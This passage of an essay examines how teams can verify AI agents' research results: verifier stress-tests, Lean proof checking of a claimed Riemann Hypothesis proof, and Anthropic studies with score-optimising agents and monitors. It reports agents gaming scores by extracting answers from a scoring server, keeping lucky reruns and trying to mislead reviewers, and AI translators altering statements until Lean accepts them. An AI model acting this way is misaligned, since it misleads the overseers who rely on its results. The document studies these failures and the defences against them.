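The conditions are easiest to meet when the milestone is an object that beats a record. For example, if the agents hand over a network with 179 comparisons, a program can test it, and nobody needs to know about the failed attempts.

But "better than the record" also implies that nobody has published anything as good, and the object itself provides no evidence of that. In another of Ganesan's quantum problems, the agents beat the record listed in the catalogue, but the catalogue was out of date, and earlier work already implied a better value. Confirming this half of the milestone requires a literature search, which may miss relevant work.

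An agent that claims no better object exists can usually show only its failed attempts to find one. For sorting networks with 31 inputs, the known bounds rule out only those with fewer than 141 comparisons. Some non-existence claims do have certificates. The equation for 252 and 198 shows that no larger common divisor exists, the Purdue agents' certified bounds show that no solution can be better than a certain value, and a machine-checked proof can settle many other cases. But there is no general method for making such certificates, and most computer scientists suspect that many non-existence claims have no short one. A commenter on the halting example describes a plan that must not contain a hidden message. Even if the plan is innocent, showing it to someone does little to prove that no message is hidden in it.

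A claim that a search was thorough is even harder to check, because confirming it requires looking at how the agents worked. In Ganesan's run on sorting networks, two of the six agents decided that further search was hopeless and returned the 180-comparison network they had started from. The other four searched and also ended at 180. A reviewer could not tell from the results which agents had searched, and would have to read their notes or logs.

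A team can replace part of this claim with one it can measure, by planting known objects and counting how many the search recovers. Ganesan used this method to test a related program, which judges claimed planets in telescope data. It accepted 47 of 60 known candidates and none of 80 random fakes. These figures give a rough error rate, but even with no errors in 80 trials, the true rate of false acceptance could be nearly 4%. Agents trying to get their claims accepted also will not produce random fakes.

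### Attacking the check before the research starts

In most of Ganesan's work, a person chose the problem and wrote the verifier, the program that checks solutions. The Infinity Machine also has an autonomous mode, in which agents do both and other agents test the verifier before the search begins.

One agent surveys the literature and picks an open problem with a published record. It writes a verifier and at least four test cases with known outcomes, and a part of the system that no agent can change runs the verifier on them. A fresh agent then looks for a more recent record and tries to construct invalid solutions that the verifier accepts. If it finds either, the task goes back for repair, up to three times. Other agents start looking for a better solution only after these checks. At the end, an agent that has never seen the verifier writes its own checker from the problem statement and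 applies it to the best solution.

Ganesan ran this mode three times on 26 October 2026 and did not intervene after launch. Two runs searched for large error-correcting codes, which are sets of words that stay distinguishable when some of their symbols are lost or altered. The third was the run on sorting networks.

| | Code for two lost symbols | Sorting network, 31 inputs | Code with mixed alphabets |
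|---|---|---|---|
| Published record | 223 words | 180 comparisons | 186 words |
| Best valid result | 223 (tie) | 180 (tie) | 186 (tie) |
| Invalid solutions tried on the verifier, all rejected | 18 | 23 | 24 |
| Cost of choosing the problem, writing the verifier and attacking it | $5.89 | $2.92 | $5.80 |
| Cost of the search | $3.46 | $4.12 | $3.60 |
| Cost of the final check and report | $0.51 | $0.55 | $0.58 |

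In the first run, the attack on the task prevented a false discovery. The agent that set up the task had taken the record, a code with 215 words, from a 2026 paper, but the attacking agent found a public leaderboard with codes of up to 223 words. Without that finding, the search could have rediscovered one of the leaderboard codes, and the final report would have called it a new record.

In the sorting-network run, the agent that wrote the task entered the ends of the scoring range in the wrong order, so larger networks scored higher. A network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record of 180 scored 0.455, and a record-breaking 179 would have scored 0.364. All the checks missed this. The test cases checked each network's validity and size, but not whether better networks scored higher. The attacking agent read the scale as its author had intended. The agent that wrote the final report noticed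 that a number didn't match but didn't find out why. If the search had found a valid network with 179 comparisons, the system would have treated it as a step backwards and left it out of the report. Ganesan suggests adding a test that better cases receive better scores.

The verifiers rejected all 65 invalid solutions, yet one task in three still had a faulty criterion. The attacks tested for only one kind of error. The three runs also provide little evidence of how well the arrangement would confirm a discovery, since none of them produced one, and the account comes from the system's only developer.

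### What the criterion costs

Ganesan spent more than half of the $27.42 for the three runs on setting up and attacking the tasks, and only 6% on the final checks and reports. Some of the setup money paid for choosing the problems, so the figures overstate the cost of the verifiers. They still show that when a result is easy to check, the careful work happens beforehand, which Wei calls front-loading. Somebody has to write the answer key for a mathematics competition or a good set of tests for a programming problem, but after that each new answer takes very little effort to check.

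A research team closely reviews the criterion instead of the outputs. Suppose experts spend 40 hours writing a criterion, trying to break it and making sure it captures what they mean, and each check then takes five hours. Confirming one milestone takes 45 hours, compared with 120 for reading the 60 outputs beneath it. If the agents submit ten attempts, each resting on 60 new outputs, the totals are 90 hours and 1,200. If a single milestone rests on 600 outputs, reading them takes 1,200 hours, but the criterion and its check still take 45. This also eases the worry about an endless chain of checks, because the criterion and the verifier stay the same size as the output grows. Freivalds' test, for example, fits into a few lines of code that an expert can read in full.

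Writing a criterion can take more time than it saves. In the same example, a criterion that will be used only once is worth writing only if that takes less than 115 hours. Wentworth may well be right that completely specifying a piece of outsourced code would take longer than writing the code did, in which case a careful review would probably be quicker. A safety policy for network filters justifies more writing time because thousands of filters can share it.

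A team may also have to repair its checking method and check again, sometimes more than once. Ganesan rewrote the planet referee four times, twice because agents had exploited loopholes in it. In the worked example, three ten-hour repairs, each followed by another five-hour check, would raise the total from 45 hours to 90, which is still less time than reading the outputs would take. Reading a little of the agents' work can make such repairs quicker. Agents exploited Ganesan's scoring rules four times, and in two cases they had described the loophole in their notes or final message before Ganesan noticed it in the scores.

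## Mathematical milestones and machine-checked proof

A checking method is worth preparing carefully when many results can use it, and nearly every theorem in mathematics can use the same one. Mathematicians write a proof in a formal language, and a small program checks every step, however many there are. In November 2026, they used this method to confirm a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, about a day after its release, although nobody had read it. A long proof may depend on every one of its lemmas, so a reader can skip little of it, which makes it look like a bad case for milestone steering.

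### How Lean checks a proof

The mathematicians used Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft in the early 2010s to verify software. Since 2023, Lean has been based at a nonprofit, the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO). The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) recounts the organization's history.

Proving a statement in Lean means constructing an object that fits it. For example, one theorem says that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, a number is even if it equals r + r for some whole number r. The proof starts with a = r + r and b = s + s, and has to supply a number that gives a + b when added to itself. The object it constructs consists of the number r + s and the steps that turn (r + s) + (r + s) into a + b.

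A user can look for those steps by hand, with a search program or with an AI model. In every case, the kernel, the small program at Lean's core, accepts a step only if one of Lean's fixed logical rules allows it. *Lean* (Subramanian, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT lecture, describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs.

Most proofs build on Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that volunteers maintain. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) says it covers much of an undergraduate degree and a good deal of graduate mathematics. Mathlib rests on three axioms, which Lean accepts without proof and few mathematicians would object to. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, the second lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third makes objects equal once a proof has grouped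 them as equivalent.

A file that Lean accepts can still prove less than it seems to. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains that an author who has no proof of a step can write "sorry" in its place and carry on. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, adds that a file may also declare extra axioms or hand part of the checking to the compiler, a much larger program than the kernel. A single command reveals all three by listing the axioms behind a theorem, but Lean cannot check whether the theorem means what its title suggests.

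Lean files can also run ordinary code. cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warns that malicious code anywhere in these files can spoil the verification. A careful checker therefore exports the finished proof as data that cannot run and gives only that data to a separate kernel.

### The Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied a function, now called the zeta function, that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. He conjectured that all of its zeros, apart from a known and uninteresting set, have real part ½. This would mean the primes are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be.

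On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page statement on his website saying that he had found a proof with Claude, the company's AI model. He also posted the proof as Lean code, but no human-readable version. Hindustan Times reported that the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge considered it unreadable. The argument starts from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. The central technique of Stepanov's proof does not work for whole numbers, but Alpöge said that he had found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude had worked out how long the chain had to be. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

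The code came to 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Hindustan Times expected the checks to take weeks. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities announced in a joint statement, quoted by Mint (2026), that they had "full confidence" in the proof and certified both the proof and the statement it proves. Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the announcement. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a record of his own checks, and HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* gives some of his timings.

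| Check | What it guards against | Who did it, and the result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all the modules | Missing files, and steps that Lean rejects | Sutherland and dozens of others; no errors |
| Run independent checkers on the exported proof | A bug in one kernel, or code that tampers with the check | Sutherland; nanoda accepted it in 27 min 42 s, con-leche in 3 min 15 s |
| List the axioms | Unfinished steps and hidden assumptions | Sutherland; only the three standard axioms |
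| Compare the theorem with Mathlib's definition | An easier statement under the same name | Sutherland and the two communities; two comparison tools found a match |

The figure of dozens comes from unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Sutherland also ran a checker called lean4lean on every module. Five modules hit a step limit and passed after he raised it.

News reports differ on whether Lean's official kernel had finished checking the proof. unwire.hk reports that all the modules passed a second run through the kernel, while *Гипотеза Римана*, a Russian report on the same record, describes the kernel as still checking the full export on 22 November. Both may be right, since replaying modules one at a time is different from checking a single export. The other checkers had already accepted the whole proof.

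Machine checking saved people a great deal of time. Reading the code at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 600 working days, and would be too fast to catch a subtle mistake. Reading the 250,000-page draft at ten pages an hour would take 25,000 hours. Nobody has published how many hours the checkers spent, but if fifty people had each spent eight hours, the total would be 400 hours, less than 2% of the time needed to read the draft. Most of those hours would have gone to repeating the same checks for reassurance.

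Completeness mattered more than length. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with a Lean library of about 600,000 lines, a small fraction of the size. Liu reported later that month that nobody had yet checked it independently and that Alpöge and Buckmaster had not released the numerical part. Without that part, others cannot run the complete proof.

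### Why the specification check was short

A kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to confirm that this statement is the Riemann Hypothesis. Mathlib already contained a short definition under that name: for every complex number s at which the zeta function is zero, if s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The definition excludes 1 because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns the zeta function an arbitrary value at 1, where it otherwise has none.

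An expert can read this in a minute. Checking that Mathlib defines the zeta function correctly is harder, and people had worked on that for years. In March 2023, David Loeffler announced in the discussion thread *Riemann zeta* that he had formalised the function's main properties in about 800 lines. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described the finished theory in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* and included a formal statement of the hypothesis. They had also used the theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which would have been difficult with a badly wrong definition. All this was published more than a year before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have shaped the definition to suit it.

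Once a reference statement exists, a program can check a submitted proof against it. One such program is SafeVerify, described on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages. It takes a file of theorems to be proved and a file of submitted proofs, and checks whether the proofs establish the theorems.

Some statements need hardly any checking. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, Claude recently completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, about fourteen million lines long, in eleven days. The theorem involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a schoolchild could check the statement.

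Proofs that use new definitions take longer to check. In May 2025, González (2025) announced in *MENTA v6* a formal proof, "verified without sorry", that a certain condition was equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. Within minutes, another user pointed to a line of code labelled in a comment as a stub of the zeta function. A valid theorem about a stand-in for the zeta function may have no bearing on the primes.

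The time needed to check a specification grows with the number of unfamiliar definitions in the statement and hardly at all with the length of the proof. If a theorem relies on 30 new definitions and an expert needs 20 minutes for each, the check takes ten hours, whether the proof has a thousand lines or seventeen million. It would probably take longer if the definitions depend on one another, and a project that invents a new field of mathematics might need hundreds of hours.

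Even a well-known conjecture's name can be ambiguous. Alpöge also announced a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, and the five main theorems that Sutherland checked include a version of it for all Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. Mathematicians sometimes use the same name for conjectures about much wider classes of functions, which these theorems don't settle. A team that had set "prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" as a milestone would have to decide which version it meant.

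### A verified proof of something else

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, by Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), describes the problem in general terms. Every check involves a claim (what an author states), an artefact (what a program runs) and a verdict (what the program reports). A good tool makes the verdict reliable for the artefact, but it has no access to the claim, so agreement between tools is no evidence that the artefact matches the claim. If the Riemann theorem had contained the wrong definition, nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean would all still have accepted it.

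OpenAI's preprint of 24 November 2026 on matrix multiplication appears to have a gap of this kind. Researchers have long looked for the smallest exponent that could replace the 3 in the n³ steps of ordinary matrix multiplication, and the preprint gives it as exactly 9/4. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, a newsletter issue on AI in science, the preprint's theorem allows methods that use division, but the Lean proof covers only methods without it.

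An exponent of exactly 9/4 means both that some method is this fast and that no method is faster. The Lean proof would establish that a fast method exists, since a method that never divides is still permitted. On its own, it would not rule out a faster method that does divide. An expert might be able to close this gap with a theorem Volker Strassen proved in 1973, which shows that division gives no real advantage in this sort of computation, at least over infinite number systems. But somebody has to notice the gap, know the theorem and check that its conditions hold. Torres describes the mismatch in a single sentence, so it may be a technicality or a serious omission.

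Eigner and colleagues take most of their examples from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by Bastounis and colleagues, which examines a Lean version of a claimed proof about fluid flow. In one estimate, the formal text required m + 5 derivatives where the written proof had m + 4. Lean's default values can also make an undefined quantity look defined. For example, Lean sets the greatest lower bound of an empty set of real numbers to 0. If somebody formalised "the first time at which the flow breaks down" as a greatest lower bound, a flow that never broke down would get a breakdown time of 0.

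Such errors are likely when an AI model does the translating and the only check is whether Lean accepts the result. The model can keep revising the file until it compiles, and may change the statement to achieve this. Eigner and colleagues cite a 2026 project that translated 26 textbooks into Lean, relied mostly on AI systems to check the meaning, and produced many incorrect statements.

Bastounis and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in natural-language definitions or always detect an unfaithful translation, so no automatic check will work in every case. A person can still establish that one short definition is right, as people had done for the Riemann Hypothesis.

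For longer statements, Eigner and colleagues propose a procedure:

1. Write down the claims and fix them before any tool runs.
2. Have each tool formalise the claim afresh, without copying another tool's version.
3. Translate every artefact literally back into a sentence and compare it with the claim.
4. Change one hypothesis or constant at a time and run the check again. If the result survives a change that should have broken it, the check never used that item.
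5. Let a person decide about every mismatch and every ambiguous phrase.

They tried part of this on an example with two claims. One claim was ambiguous, so they tested both readings, and the tools proved one reading and refuted the other. An automatic translator would have had to choose between them, and might have chosen the provable one. A single small run is weak evidence of how often the procedure would catch a wrong statement in difficult mathematics.

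Authors can make the comparison easier by disclosing where the formal and written versions differ. *On the number of elite primes* (2026) lists what its Lean code leaves out and reports the axioms behind each of its 110 theorems. Some results depend on the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, but the code assumes two standard consequences of the hypothesis instead of stating it. Somebody would have to derive those consequences in Lean before Alpöge's proof could complete these results there.

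For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents found the proofs and wrote the Lean code. A guide to the code matches each numbered statement in the paper to its formal version and lists the differences. The author checked the main Lean definitions and statements. He also read the main text and reviewed the appendix proofs, which he could perhaps have skipped if he had only wanted to know whether the theorems were true. Lean FRO's registry, Palomar, publishes the exact statement of each verified result with reviewers' comments, and Lean FRO plans to expand the registry's coverage.

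An undisclosed assumption does more harm. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, and the company Logical Intelligence soon announced that it had formalised the whole paper. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted by skybrian-links.exe.xyz, examined the code with a colleague. The code proved that the refutation follows from a deep theorem of number theory, but assumed the theorem itself. This is useful because the theorem was already established, but a reader who heard only that Lean had accepted the paper would have expected a complete formal proof.

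### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The Riemann proof was complete, and there was one famous statement to compare it with. By contrast, on 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems, and grouped them into 372 families of related results. Eigner and colleagues report that, according to the repository, about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. If each family has one main result, about 156 have a formal proof and 216 do not.

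For the formalised results, the remaining work is mostly to check the definitions, the hypotheses and whether the formal statements match the paper. Each new area of mathematics brings new definitions to check. Experts may be able to do this work in hours, while a full review would take weeks.

The unformalised results need ordinary refereeing. Reviewing 216 of them at ten working days each would take one expert more than eight years. OpenAI warned that some of the results could have problems, and a company representative said about 50% of the results were published without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which cites Retraction Watch. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI consulted a panel of mathematicians on how to release the work, but that the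 panel has not endorsed the results.

Errors appeared within a day. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes how OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others. Some revisions repaired mistakes in proofs, which a kernel catches, but others corrected statements or clarified hypotheses, and a kernel does not help with those problems.

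Seventeen manuscripts out of 722 is 2.4%, but this counts only the problems that OpenAI had found and announced by then. Liu reports that OSVerify, an AI reviewer he presents as one of his group's systems, later found mistakes in 11 of the preprints. He doesn't say how many it examined, so these findings don't give an error rate.

Human readers have had difficulty even getting started. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* summarises an article by the mathematician Melissa Lee, who describes a senior colleague coming across a result on a problem he had long thought especially interesting. He said that if a journal had sent him the manuscript to referee, he would have rejected it at once as incomprehensible. The result could still be correct, but confirming it by reading would be slow, so a Lean proof would be worth having.

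Agents can formalise a proof quickly. OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes result in 88 hours and took another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A team that uses mathematical milestones to guide its work could require a Lean proof for acceptance and leave papers unread until the agents supply one. Agents will not always manage this, so some true results would have to wait to be accepted.

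### Three old objections

Critics doubted machine verification long before AI systems wrote proofs. In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, discuss it, simplify it and use it in their own work. Formal verifications of software, they wrote, are too long and dull for anyone to do this, so they cannot earn trust in the same way. Three objections of this kind apply to the Riemann proof.

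No formal method can certify the step from an informal idea of what people want to a formal specification of it. DeMillo and his co-authors were right about this, and the cases above support them. But the step is much smaller for many theorems than for software. The Riemann Hypothesis fits in one sentence whose terms mathematicians have used for over a century, while the specification of an air-traffic system might fill volumes.

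Another objection is that the checker, or kernel, is also a program and may contain bugs, so it would need its own checker, and so on without end. Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times notes, but a bug in one kernel is unlikely to appear in another that different people wrote in a different language. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of kernels, lists versions in C++, Rust, Haskell, C# and the typesetting language TeX. Someone trying to pass off a false proof would need to find a flaw that all the kernels share.

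Programmers can also prove things about the checker. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a kernel written in Lean, partly so that its developers can formally verify it. Mint reports that two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. A program has to check those proofs as well, so the regress continues. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem also implies that a consistent system as strong as Lean's can't prove its own consistency, so a proof of this kind has to assume something that Lean's axioms don't provide. People still have to trust the axioms, a few short programs and the hardware. They already trusted most of this before November, and checking another seventeen million lines will not require them to trust anything more.

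A harder objection to answer concerns utility. If nobody understands a proof, people may learn that the theorem is true without gaining the ideas that make proofs valuable. NTV's *Levent Alpöge 1 milyon dolarlık ödülü alabilecek mi?* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told the BBC he was thrilled to see the problem solved but found it a little unsatisfying that no human fully grasps the proof.

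Still, a theorem can be useful before anyone understands its proof. Large parts of number theory have been proved only on the assumption that the generalised hypothesis is true. Where that assumption matches one of the five theorems, the results are now unconditional, even if nobody understands the theorem's proof. The objection is strongest when people hoped to learn a method from the proof, in which case "the hypothesis is proved" was the wrong milestone to choose.

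### Three criteria for one theorem

Whether the Riemann Hypothesis now counts as proved depends on the criterion for acceptance. One possible criterion is whether the kernel accepts the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's summary of its rules. A third possible criterion is whether people understand the argument.

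| Criterion | What has to happen | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the proof, and the statement is the right one | Programs check the proof; a few experts vouch for the definition | Met, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities |
| The Clay Institute's rules | A qualifying outlet publishes it, two years pass and mathematicians accept it | Not met; the institute's website listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November |
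| People understand it | Experts extract a readable argument and can explain it | Work has begun |

The Clay rules are too slow for directing research. Even if a journal had published the proof on the day it appeared, the institute could not have considered the prize before November 2028. The wait gives mathematicians time to find mistakes in a proof that only people have read. It matters less when several independent kernels have accepted the proof. The institute also has to settle who deserves the money. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that discussions were continuing and that the rules dated from before AI.

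Understanding takes the most skilled time and has no clear end. On 24 November three mathematicians, Sahay, Sawin and Silberman, proposed a Polymath project on the proof, Torres reports. The name dates from 2009, when Timothy Gowers used his blog to invite anyone with an idea to help solve a problem in public, according to Quanta Magazine. Their project would coordinate the checking and simplification, turn the Lean code into a readable proof, work out how the proof relates to earlier papers and explore the new mathematics in it. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has already circulated a draft explanation.

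A similar effort is under way for Alpöge's August result on the six-dimensional sphere. Quanta Magazine quotes the mathematician Abouzaid as saying that the Lean proof is making people confident that the statement is correct, but that the work of digesting the argument has "just begun". Another mathematician, Phillip Engel, has written a note that streamlines the argument. He reviewed the work himself, doing all the computations he needed to be convinced that the result is true.

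A team directing automated research would choose between these criteria according to its next step. If its agents will use the theorem as a lemma, it is enough that the kernel accepts the proof and that the specification has been soundly checked. If people want to decide whether the same method might work on other problems, somebody has to understand it, at least in outline. Alpöge expects others to simplify the 250,000-page argument massively, perhaps immediately, so it may be better to wait a little for a much shorter version.

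## Milestones defined by a measured score

In machine learning and much of engineering, a research team usually aims to bring a number to a certain level rather than to prove a theorem. The hydrologists, for example, ask for a 20% cut in forecast error. Once the test exists, confirming such a milestone requires little time from skilled people.

### What a score takes for granted

A score shows how one system did on one set of test cases. Anyone who treats it as proof of a milestone also assumes that the agents had not seen the test, that they could not interfere with the measurement, and that the score tracks the goal.

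Researchers use held-out tests to measure performance on data or tasks that the research system never had access to. Hiding the questions may not be enough, because agents can also learn from the scores. Suppose a test has 200 questions, and agents submit 150 models that would each get half of all such questions right. If the models' mistakes are independent, the best one should score about 59% by luck, and it would fall back to about 50% on fresh questions. A held-out test therefore loses some of its value each time the agents learn a score from it.

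The measurement must also stay out of the agents' reach, which the flood test does not if it runs their cleaning script.

It is harder to ensure that the score reflects the goal. A score often stands in for a property people can't measure directly. Suppose ordinary days account for 90% of the current forecast's total error and floods for 10%. A new forecast that cuts the error on ordinary days by 28% but raises it on flood days by 50% would just meet the 20% target, yet its flood warnings would be worse.

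### Nine agents and one score

Two studies that Anthropic published in 2026 test these assumptions, because the agents in them tried hard to raise a score. Both concern alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. People may later face a similar problem when they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main experiment, a small model judged which of two chat replies was better, and a model about eight times its size had to learn from those unreliable judgements.

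The score was "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is what the strong student scores after training on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, a method that brings the student to 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. The agents did not have the test answers, but they could send predictions to a separate server for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, the kind researchers use to choose between methods. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten across hundreds of hours of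 work.

The researchers therefore tested two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding tasks not used in the search. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still about twice the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding.

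The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's commercial models, using the company's production training system. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues describe it as one of several top methods, with a PGR of 0.78, although The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* says the winning method failed in production, and Anthropic's summary calls it the most effective one. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the larger model's preferences too crudely, and they tried only one way of doing so. The trial is therefore weak evidence against the agents' methods in general, but it shows that a team could have met the milestone "PGR above 0.75 on the chat data" without having a method that improved the model it sells.

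### How the shortcuts came to light

The agents also found ways to raise the score without getting better at weak-to-strong supervision. Some exploited accidental patterns in the data. Others extracted information about the answers from the scoring server, kept their luckiest run, or worked out the answers without using the weak teacher. The researchers had not predicted these shortcuts, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the offending entries.

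On mathematics and coding, methods that relied on patterns in the data also scored well on a test drawn from different or harder problems, because the same patterns held there. Someone had to look at how a method worked to see that it solved the wrong problem. Anthropic concludes that automated research needs tests that agents can't tamper with and people to inspect both the results and the methods.

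This concedes only part of the objection that review is still needed, because a team can ignore the hundreds of methods that scored badly. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to propose them. This will hold only while people can understand the methods, and the researchers expect agents rewarded only for scores to eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify.

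### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a larger study with a much better defended test in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, and each method had about half an hour of training on one processor.

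For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. The evaluator measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method had closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 36% on another would score 48%. The agents could not succeed by mastering a single test, because a method that made no progress on one of the benchmarks would score zero. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

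Agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, so they did not need to see the test questions. The evaluator ran under a separate user account that the agents could not read, and it returned only overall numbers. Chen and colleagues added several other safeguards, including Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to another to provoke bad behaviour.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | What happened |
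|---|---|---|
| A held-out benchmark that the agents never saw or heard of | Methods that work only on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve | The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten failures |
| Petri audits | Methods that work only on benchmark-style questions | The selected method did better on almost every failure and conversation length |
| Tests of general ability | Fixes that damage the model in other ways | The reported methods passed, but the tests catch only large drops |
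| A write-up frozen before training | Explanations made up after the result | Each result went out with its original write-up |
| AI monitors that read the code | Forbidden data, and write-ups that misdescribe the method | The evaluator refused to score unapproved code |
| An AI scan of each agent's full record | Cheating that the other safeguards missed | It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases |

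Some of the held-out benchmarks were more similar than others to the ones the agents worked on. For power seeking, the researchers held back some of the text-adventure games from the same collection. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, they used a different format that required the model to operate tools. Success in a different format is better evidence that a fix will work in ordinary use.

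Chen and colleagues then used the held-out scores to choose which of the leading methods to audit and to try on models up to 4.7 times larger. A score used for selection can no longer serve as the final test, so they used Petri for that, which had played no part in the selection. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released model. Petri could not also be the final test in this experiment because the agent was trying to raise the Petri score.

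One of the tests of general ability measures how precisely a model follows instructions. The reported methods lowered this score for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. All ten still passed, because with 200 test items the check rejects a method only when the score drops by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues state this limit and say that the check rules out a collapse. In its shorter summary, Anthropic says that Claude found fixes "without degrading capabilities", which is more than the check can establish. Someone who read only "passed" next to each method would have missed this. Finding it required looking at the scores and the rule for passing, but not reviewing the agents' code.

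Chen and colleagues regard all these measurements as proxies for how a model behaves in use. Whether any score can settle a question of safety is a matter of judgement. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements persist after heavy further training on other tasks.

### Who reviewed the methods

The human researchers in the August study came close to milestone steering. The agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than people could have inspected by rerunning them, and the researchers learned from scores which ones worked. But Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agents, read the code of every method before it ran.

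The monitor checked that a method used no benchmark data, copied no behaviour from the agent or another advanced model, and generated no data with a larger model. Another monitor compared the write-up with the code and rejected the method if the write-up left out a detail needed to reproduce it. Approval applied only to that exact code, so an agent that edited its code had to apply again. After each run, another monitor read the agents' records, including their written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reread every record that looked suspicious.

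So the study still used detailed review, but a model did it. In most of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating, the agent had rerun the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it had imitated a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the reviewer. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result. These figures are reliable only if the monitor caught most of the cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it did, because the current model tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

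The researchers reviewed the tests by hand, inspecting about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each benchmark before accepting it. With four to six safety benchmarks for each failure, that comes to roughly 2,000 to 3,000 items. Inspecting them at two minutes each would take 67 to 100 hours, while reviewing 1,601 methods at two hours each would take about 3,200 hours. The inspection time would stay the same even if the agents tried ten times as many methods.

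How much of the model's reading was necessary depends on the milestone. Any team that trusts the score needs something like the ban on benchmark data, which protects the measurement. Chen and colleagues also banned copying a stronger model, because they wanted to know whether the agents' own methods caused the improvement, which they couldn't tell from the score. A small model that learned honesty by imitating Claude would be just as honest, and its score would be just as real.

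### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

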